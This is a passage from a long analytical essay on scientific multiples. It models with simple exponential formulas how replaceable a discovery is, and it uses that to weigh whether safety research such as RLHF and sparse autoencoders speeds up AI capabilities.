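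One gap is a very poor guide to that average. For an exponential wait with mean m, 2.5 per cent of waits are shorter than 0.0253m and 2.5 per cent are longer than 3.69m. A 95 per cent interval for the mean, given a single gap g, therefore runs

from g/3.69 = 0.27g to g/0.0253 = 39.5g.

A gap of two months fits an expected delay of about two weeks, and it also fits one of six and a half years.

More gaps would help if they were a fair sample, but published twins are not. With ten gaps from a fair sample, the interval would shrink to between 0.59 and 2.09 times their average, so an average of two months would put the expected delay between five weeks and a little over four months. With published twins, collecting more gaps can narrow the interval around a wrong estimate.

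### Why the gaps we see are short

When one team publishes, some rivals stop and others write follower papers. Hill and Stein could observe this because structural biologists record when they collect their data. Teams that lost a race before depositing their structure took 1.3 years longer to get from data to deposit than teams that lost afterwards. They also tended to add further structures, write more about what the protein does, and use the winner's result to solve their own. Teams that had already deposited when they lost were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish. A rival who is close to finishing therefore still publishes a twin paper, while one who is a year behind publishes a different paper or none.

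Patent data suggest that publication sometimes does little to stop rivals from duplicating work. When the American patent office began to publish applications after 18 months, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5 to 15 per cent, according to research that Clancy cites. Many inventors apparently don't search the records. Preprints probably stop more rivals in machine learning.

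Machine-learning conferences add another cutoff for what counts as concurrent work. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, work that came out less than two months before the submission deadline counts as independent unless the papers share an author. ICLR also uses two months, counted from publication at a refereed venue, and does not require comparisons with papers that exist only as preprints. NeurIPS (2026) set a fixed date, 1 March, but any paper that influenced a submission counts as earlier work whatever its date. Authors can easily call their work concurrent if they publish five weeks after a rival, but usually not if they publish five months after, even if they worked just as independently.

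The next table shows how the evidence changes if we recognise a twin only when it appears within three months of the first paper. We calculated the figures ourselves from the exponential formula.

| True mean wait | Share of ideas with a visible twin | Average visible gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 95% | 0.8 months |
| 3 months | 63% | 1.3 months |
| 1 year | 22% | 1.4 months |
| 3 years | 8% | 1.5 months |
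| 30 years | 0.8% | 1.5 months |

If only twins that appear within three months are counted, the average gap is about a month and a half whether rivals would have needed 3 years or 30. When the expected wait is much longer than the cutoff, a twin is about equally likely to appear at any point within the three months, so the average falls in the middle. But almost ten times as many ideas would have a twin if the expected wait were 3 years rather than 30.

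A twin is therefore evidence of a short expected delay, but most of that evidence comes from the twin's existence rather than the length of the gap. Suppose that out of 1,000 ideas, 100 have a mean wait of 3 years and 900 have a mean wait of 30 years. The first group will produce about 8 visible twins and the second 7 or 8. Learning that an idea has a twin raises the chance that it belongs to the faster group from 10 to about 52 per cent, and that chance barely changes if the gap was one week instead of ten.

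*Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?* (Lipton 2011) describes a model of this kind that Ken Regan devised for mathematical proofs. If other mathematicians would produce one proof every 20 years on average, and a second proof counts as independent only if it appears within three months of the first, the chance of a shared discovery is about 1 in 80. With a cutoff of a year and a typical wait of 25 years, the chance is 4 per cent. This puzzled Lipton, because twin proofs seemed more common than that among the big results Lipton knew best. Even 4 per cent may be too high for theorems in general, because the 25-year figure came from five results that all had twins. Lipton suspected that the discoveries were not really independent, and many readers of the post agreed.

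### When a new tool changes the rate

A commenter on that post, whom another reader takes to be the mathematician Tim Gowers, objects to treating a problem's difficulty as fixed, because new results improve the available tools and can turn a hopeless problem into a reasonable one. The commenter's example is the Poincaré conjecture, which became much easier after Richard Hamilton's work, even though only one person went on to prove it.

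Another reader supplied a case from knot theory. Within a few days in late September and early October 1984, a journal received four papers announcing the same algebraic tool for telling knots apart, now called the HOMFLY polynomial. The editors judged that the groups had worked completely independently, although recent work by Vaughan Jones had inspired all of them. According to the reader, mathematicians could easily have found the polynomial in the 1960s. The gap of a few days shows how fast the field moved after Jones's work, but it doesn't reflect the twenty years before that, when the polynomial went undiscovered.

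To put this in the model, let the discovery rate be a before the new tool arrives and b afterwards. A discovery made s years before the tool has an expected delay of

(1 − e^(−as))/a + e^(−as)/b.

Suppose a is 0.1 per year, b is 4 per year, and the first discoverer is two years ahead of the tool. The expected delay is about two years for that discoverer, but three months for someone who makes the same discovery just after the tool arrives. If rivals publish within weeks of each other after the tool arrives, the gap between them is relevant to the three-month estimate but is very little evidence about the two-year one.

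The rate of discovery seems to have changed in the case of flow matching. Three groups found it in the 23 months after the result that made it possible, an average of about one every eight months. The second and third papers appeared within 29 days of the first, which would have had a less than 1 per cent chance of happening if the rate had been constant. The conference deadline and the growing interest in diffusion models probably explain most of this clustering.

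AI systems can change the discovery rate even more abruptly. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) describes how biologists gained access in July 2021 to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2. The protein races used to estimate the discovery rate all took place before 2018, so they are a poor guide to how long a structure would go unsolved now. In mathematics, Gowers reports in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* that GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

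### Connected rivals, growing fields and hidden importance

The model also adds up the rates of all the rivals as if they worked independently. Suppose ten groups each have a 10 per cent chance of finding an idea within a year. If their chances are independent, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of them will find it in that time. If they all use the same methods and so succeed or fail together, that chance rises to 90 per cent, the same as for a single group. Such correlation between rivals may partly explain the long tail that Li and colleagues found.

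Rivals also affect each other's timing. In a model by Hill and Stein (2025), scientists weigh the benefit of improving a project against the risk that someone else will publish first, so they rush the projects with the most competition. Without the first group, the second might have taken longer over its paper, in which case the gap is shorter than the delay that the first group's absence would have caused. Meta may have published its paper sooner because of the blog post on position interpolation.

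How much a field's growth shortens the expected delay for an idea depends on how many of the new researchers work on that idea. Annual submissions to ICLR rose 24-fold in eight years. A delay of two years would fall to one month if all the extra researchers worked on the same ideas as before, but it would stay at two years if they spread out over 24 times as many ideas. Hisano and Sornette found the second pattern in mathematics, where the number of new conjectures grew by about 2 per cent a year, roughly in step with the world's population.

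Machine learning is probably somewhere in between. ICML complained in 2026 of authors who submit many papers with small variations on the same theme, a problem made worse by generative AI. Those papers increase the number of submissions but add little to the search for new ideas. But researchers also crowd onto the projects that look most promising, so growth is likely to shorten the delay most for ideas that already look important.

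Other ideas look important only in hindsight, and averaging their discovery rates with those of popular ideas makes the expected delay look too short. Suppose the average rate is 0.1 per year. If every idea has that rate, 14 per cent will still be undiscovered after twenty years. If half the ideas have a rate of 0.2 and nobody is looking for the other half, 51 per cent will be undiscovered, and the expected delay is infinite. We also tend to judge how many rivals an idea had by how famous it is now. Estimating the rate for diffusion models from the number of people who work on them today would give far too short a delay for 2015.

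### Person absent, paper unwritten, paper late

People who ask what would have happened without a discovery may have any of three situations in mind, and each has a different answer.

If a researcher had never entered the field, their other contributions would be missing too. Losing any one of the four groups that discovered the HOMFLY polynomial might have delayed it by only a few days, but without Jones's earlier work, all four might have been much later. Yang Song's 2020 work prompted all three flow matching papers, so Song's absence could have delayed the method by far more than 23 days. In a large team, though, colleagues may finish the work without the missing member, so the transformer paper might still have been written without one of its eight authors.

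If the person stays in the field but never writes the paper, the expected delay is 1/λ, where λ is the rate at which everyone else would make the discovery. The term "replaceable" describes this case. The field also gains whatever the person does instead, so the net loss is smaller than the value of having the idea sooner. Someone who leaves a crowded problem for a neglected one may speed up the field overall.

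If the group finishes the work but publishes it later by a time d, the field waits for the group or for a rival, whichever comes first. The expected delay is

(1 − e^(−λd))/λ,

which is always less than d. If a group holds back a result for six months and rivals need a year on average, the field gets the idea 4.7 months later. If rivals need only two months on average, it gets the idea 1.9 months later. A long-neglected idea would arrive almost the full six months late. Holding back a paper therefore makes the most difference when no one else is close, provided that word of the result doesn't leak out and set rivals to work.

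### The cases compared

The table gives a range for the expected delay if each paper had never been written. The ranges are judgements, not confidence intervals. Where the groups were clearly independent, the gap between their papers usually sets the lower end. The upper end depends on how long the idea had been within reach, how many people were close to it, and how easy it was to test.

| Case | Gap | Independence | Shared trigger | Expected delay |
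| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unclonable encryption, 2026 | 3 hours | Separate people, same model | A talk and a new model | Hours to weeks |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, 2026 | 1 day | Good, but similar training data | Stronger models | Days to weeks |
| Majority-vote rewards, 2025 | About 2 weeks | Good | R1 and its open copies | 2 weeks to 2 months |
| Position interpolation, 2023 | Under a month | Strong | LLaMA | Days to 3 months |
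| Flow matching, 2022 | 23 days | Strong | Success of diffusion models | 3 weeks to 6 months |
| Written steps, OpenAI and Google, 2021 | Weeks | Good | Large language models | 1 to 6 months |
| Written steps, game players, 2020 | 14 months | Unclear | GPT-3 | 6 to 18 months |
| Exact speculative decoding, 2022 | About 2 months | Fair, same parent company | None known | 2 months to 2 years |
| DPO's derivation, 2023 | Under a month | Weak | ChatGPT and LLaMA | 3 months to 2 years |
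| Transformer, 2017 | No known twin | None to assess | None known | 6 months to 3 years |
| Diffusion models, 2015 | 4 years | Strong | None known | 2 to 6 years |
| Backpropagation, 1970 | 4 years | Strong | None known | 4 to 15 years |

Position interpolation and DPO's derivation both have gaps of less than a month, but the upper end of the range for the expected delay is eight times as high for DPO because the only closely related work came from the same university.

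Each range applies to the time when the discovery was made. Someone who had found flow matching in early 2021 would probably have brought it forward by more than a year. A delay of days or weeks is plausible for the Exponential Time Hypothesis only because two companies had models capable of refuting it by October 2026. A mathematician who had refuted it in 2010 might have been 16 years ahead.

The two four-year gaps are the most informative in the table because neither Werbos nor Song knew of the earlier work. But they are consistent with an expected delay of anywhere from 1.4 to 33 years, and they are a selected sample, like Cavendish's rediscovered results.

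## The use of the argument in judging safety research

Some work meant to make AI safer also makes it more capable or easier to sell. Researchers who do this work may reply that someone else would soon have produced the same gain, so they did little harm. Safety researchers have debated this defense most in the case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that DPO later simplified. People worried about advanced AI did much of the early work on RLHF, which then helped OpenAI turn a language model into ChatGPT.

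### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he recalls that most machine-learning researchers he had talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. So they took no interest in the harder problems that come next, such as how people can judge work they do not fully understand. He wanted to get the simple version working so that research on those problems could start.

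In response to the charge of speeding up AI, he argued that RLHF had so far added little to companies' profits, and that as it became more valuable it also became "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". He also expects safety research to contribute only a small part of total progress, because safety researchers are few, are not trying to speed AI up, and work in a field where each extra person adds less. In a later footnote he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a per cent over those years, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days.

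The record of multiples only partly supports the claim about RLHF. Riad Akrour and colleagues had trained simulated agents on people's preferences by 2012, so the general idea had more than one source. But there is no clearly independent second case of RLHF for language models. DeepMind used it for a chatbot called Sparrow two months before ChatGPT came out, but DeepMind staff had co-written the 2017 paper that launched Christiano's project, and Geoffrey Irving had moved there after starting OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models. Anthropic used it too, and its founders came from OpenAI. Other companies would very probably have adopted RLHF once chatbots made money, but we can't infer how soon from groups this closely connected.

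A critic in the comments on Christiano's post thought the harm was much larger. The critic put ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well, and that the free and convenient chat format mattered more. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because they expected more of the new money to go directly into building general-purpose AI. Most of this dispute is about publicity, which twin papers provide no evidence about.

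### Whether early gains compound

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* raises three objections to the argument that research is replaceable. First, research is not an efficient market, because few people work at the cutting edge and they were under little financial pressure before ChatGPT. Second, a small early gain can compound into a large one. Third, if every safety researcher dismissed their own contribution as replaceable, the contributions would still add up.

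The point about markets fits the history well. Sohl-Dickstein introduced diffusion models five years before someone made them work, and simpler alternatives to RLHF multiplied only after ChatGPT. But Christiano had said that RLHF became *increasingly* certain, which is consistent with it having few rivals in 2017. He added in the comments that others would have done it later, "when it mattered". If he is right, even a head start of several years did limited harm, because companies hardly used the method for most of that time.

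Conjecture illustrated compounding with a graph of two exponential curves, in which a slight early rise brings one curve to a dangerous level of capability years before the other. Rohin Shah, who also raised the objection to compounding in the dispute over chain of thought, answered that the early rise was large, equal to all the progress the field would make in a third to a half of the time remaining. A doubling looks tiny on the flat early part of an exponential curve, but it still represents a full doubling time's work.

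The mathematics supports Shah. If capability C grows according to dC/dt = kC, and a result multiplies C by *m*, the field reaches every later level sooner by

(log m)/k,

which is the time it would have needed to make the same gain without the result. If capability doubles every year, a 5 per cent gain is worth 26 days, whether it comes this year or in ten years.

Conjecture replied that the graph was only meant to aid intuition, and gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment. Suppose that total investment is $200 billion and that both amounts grow at 20 per cent a year. After ten years the extra $2 billion has grown to $12.4 billion, but because the original total has grown at the same rate, investment is still only 20 days ahead of where it would have been.

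Conjecture's claim would still fail if growth were faster than exponential, a possibility one commenter raised, as long as the pace of progress depends only on how far the field has got. A field that is a week ahead then follows the same path a week earlier. Its lead stays at one week, even though each week contains more progress as growth speeds up.

Progress also depends on things that a new idea does not speed up, such as the construction of chip factories, so the lead it creates shrinks. A commenter who appears to be Christiano guessed that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring later milestones forward by only half a year. If a year close to the arrival of dangerous AI is worth twice as much to safety research as a year now, the loss and the gain cancel out. Another commenter in the thread reported that preliminary data on AI and other technologies showed no slowdown after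 a large advance, though without rigorous statistics. If that holds up, less of the lost time would be recovered than the first commenter guessed.

### A lead of nine days

A simple example shows how much one paper might speed up a field. Suppose a result saves the whole field 5 per cent of its effort, and a rival would have published it six months later. The field then does 182 days' worth of work in 173 days, so later work comes about nine days sooner. The lead stops growing after the six months, because the field would have had the rival's result by then. For small savings, the lead is roughly the share of effort saved multiplied by the expected delay.

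| Assumptions | Later work comes sooner by |
| --- | --- |
| 5 per cent saved, rival six months behind | 9 days |
| 5 per cent saved, rival two years behind | 37 days |
| 25 per cent saved, rival six months behind | 46 days |
| 25 per cent saved, rival two years behind | 183 days |

Few papers save an entire field 5 per cent of its effort, so nine days is a generous estimate for most of them. But a small chance of a very long wait can account for most of the expected delay. If rivals have a 90 per cent chance of needing one month and a 10 per cent chance of needing ten years, a 5 per cent saving gives an average lead of 20 days, even though the most likely lead is a day and a half. A wait that long is hard to rule out, because any estimate from a single gap is so uncertain.

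The calculation also leaves out money and attention. A result that persuades investors to spend more, or brings new companies into the field, can speed up work that has no technical connection with it. This is why estimates of how much ChatGPT sped up AI progress were measured in weeks, while Christiano's guess for his own research was a few days.

AI tools could change the result in either direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and more output need not mean more discoveries. But if research ran four times as fast, the rival in the toy case would be six weeks behind, and the lead would fall to about two days. On the other hand, a result that improves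 the AI tools might save far more than 5 per cent of the field's effort.

### When every group makes the same excuse

Conjecture's third objection is the strongest. Suppose ten safety groups each have a discovery rate of 0.2 per year for some idea, and everyone else has a combined rate of 0.2. When one group publishes, the other nine and the outsiders have a combined rate of 2 per year, so they would have taken another six months on average to find the idea. If later work is brought forward by 5 per cent of the delay avoided, the group can truthfully say that it brought that work forward by only nine days. But if none of the ten groups had worked on the idea, the outsiders would have taken five years on average, so the ten groups together brought later work forward by three months.

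Merton had the same worry about funders who support only one group per problem. A group deciding only for itself can treat the others' plans as fixed, but a funder, a professional community or a large laboratory decides for many groups at once and has to consider what would happen if they all held back.

The comment that appears to be Christiano's avoids this mistake by estimating the effect of the whole safety field. Let A be the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, and B the amount each one speeds up capabilities compared with someone working on capabilities directly. Let C be how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. The harm from the whole field, as a share of its benefit, is then

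A × B × C.

With A between 1 and 10 per cent, B at 10 per cent and C at 10, the harm is 1 to 10 per cent of the benefit. The commenter thought many people in the safety community would put B nearer 100 per cent, and that some would put it at 1,000 per cent for the best safety work, which would make the harm one to ten times the benefit. RLHF shows why B is hard to guess. If a few projects cause most of the speed-up, the typical safety project is a bad guide to the average.

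### The benefit is replaceable too

The A × B × C estimate doesn't include replaceability, and mostly doesn't need to. If someone else would have published the same paper six months later, publishing it now brings both its harms and its benefits forward by six months. A researcher who discounts the harm for that reason has to discount the benefit by the same amount.

Sparse autoencoders are a good example from safety research itself. They are a tool for interpreting neural networks. A single unit inside a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to tell what the model is representing. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list of internal values x as a sum of a few patterns d_i from a large dictionary, each with a strength f_i. Training minimises

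‖x − Σ f_i d_i‖² + λ Σ |f_i|.

The first term keeps the sum close to the original values, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. Researchers hope that each remaining pattern corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic.

Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on 15 September 2023. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied the same general method to a small transformer, on 4 October. The groups worked separately, but Anthropic researchers had prompted both efforts in 2022 by describing the underlying problem and suggesting this kind of solution. Lee Sharkey, one of Cunningham's coauthors, had published early results with colleagues at Conjecture that December. The papers are probably a case of simultaneous discovery, though each group could have learned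 from public progress reports roughly where the other was heading.

If Anthropic's researchers had worried that their paper might help people build more capable models, they could have pointed out that Cunningham's was already public. But Cunningham's paper, published 19 days earlier, had also provided much of the safety benefit. If the method saved interpretability researchers 5 per cent of their effort, getting it 19 days sooner saved them about one day of work.

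Researchers have since become less optimistic about sparse autoencoders. Anthropic applied them to a commercial model in 2024 and found millions of patterns, but in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that they did worse than a much simpler technique at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and made them a lower priority. Researchers still use them and related tools to explore what models represent. This lowers the value of the 2023 papers because the method itself is less useful than it had seemed, regardless of who published it.

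The discount helps a project's case only if others would have produced the harmful part sooner than the useful part. Suppose a result saves both capabilities and safety researchers 5 per cent of their effort, and C is 10, which appears to be Christiano's value. If rivals are six months behind on both parts, the harm is ten times the benefit, and a shorter delay would reduce both without changing that ratio. If rivals would take six months to find the commercial use but five years to find the safety use, the result brings capabilities forward by 9 days and safety by 91, so the harm equals the benefit.

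Commercially useful safety research is plausibly easier to replace than other safety research, because companies pay for it. Five groups published simpler alternatives to RLHF within five months, while no one is known to have independently duplicated the test of random rewards, which mainly helped people avoid a mistake. Christiano's defence of RLHF relies on a difference of this kind. He argued that companies would have built RLHF once it was profitable, but that safety researchers needed it earlier to start on the harder problems.

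The critic in Christiano's comments objected that people had defended RLHF work by saying both that others would do it anyway and that it might not happen without safety researchers. Christiano answered that he had never doubted others would do it, and that the value was in doing it sooner. He then conceded that most of the follow-up research had not worked well on models as weak as GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF. He called this the most compelling argument against his work's impact. It discounts the benefit of the work for replaceability, as consistency requires if the harm is discounted, and it weakens his case more than the claim that early gains compound.

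### Inevitability as a reason to go faster

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all human work, has used multiples to argue that its goal is inevitable. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, quote Merton's claim that singletons are what needs special explanation. Their examples of multiples include Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, who found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain, who each ran a jet engine in 1937. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it.

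Lists of this kind leave out ideas that could have been discovered earlier than they were, and Merton's claim has no time limit. In the essay's example from AI, enough computing power for GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. That gap is how long OpenAI took after the hardware was ready. The time its rivals took to match GPT-4 is a better measure of whether OpenAI was replaceable. They took about a year after its release, even with the advantage of knowing it could be done.

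Multiples are also the wrong evidence for the essay's larger claim. They show what happens when one inventor is missing and the rest carry on. They are weak evidence of what happens when governments restrain everyone at once, as in the case where all ten groups hold back. Barnett and colleagues offer separate evidence on that, such as the failure of American controls on encryption in the 1990s, but they accept that delay may be possible, and delay is what matters for replaceability.

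They also argue for going faster, promising medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives and inviting engineers to help bring automation sooner. But if others would have automated the economy at nearly the same time, the company brings those cures forward very little. If it brings them forward by years, it brings any harm forward by years too. Shah had similarly told Conjecture in 2023 that the prospect of others soon doing the same work is a reason to think its harm is small, but not a reason to do it.

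In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects Mechanize's determinism and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. The long waits in deep learning support a modest version of this claim. If the expected delay is days for one idea and years for another, moving researchers from the first to the second changes the order in which the ideas arrive. But the change may not last long, and researchers who leave a very profitable technology are easy to replace.

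Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, however well meant it is. Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power that very advanced AI would give people, even if it never escapes their control. If so, C is higher than most safety researchers assume, because making AI obedient would not remove the danger. Evidence from multiples cannot settle whether Nielsen is right about the danger, but it can help assess the claim that alignment work speeds progress. That claim is about the combined work of many people, so showing that each paper's result was also found independently would not answer it.

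The essay *What just happened?* criticises people inside AI companies for "extremely motivated reasoning about counterfactuals", in which they imagine whatever suits them about what would have happened without their safety work. The evidence on expected delays is imprecise enough to make this easy. Even honest safety researchers may misjudge the counterfactual. If they overestimate how close their rivals are, as Hill and Stein's structural biologists did, they will think their own work more replaceable than it is.

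Conjecture wanted a higher standard of proof for any argument that excuses speeding up AI, because money and prestige already favour such work. Shah replied that the two safety groups where Shah had worked did not have these incentives, and thought that many safety researchers faced social pressure against such work. A written forecast would be useful whichever view is right. Before starting a project, a group could name the rivals it expects to publish the same result, predict when they will publish, and record the harm and benefit it expects from being first. If it then decides not to publish, or publishes late, it could check the forecast against the rivals' actual publication dates.
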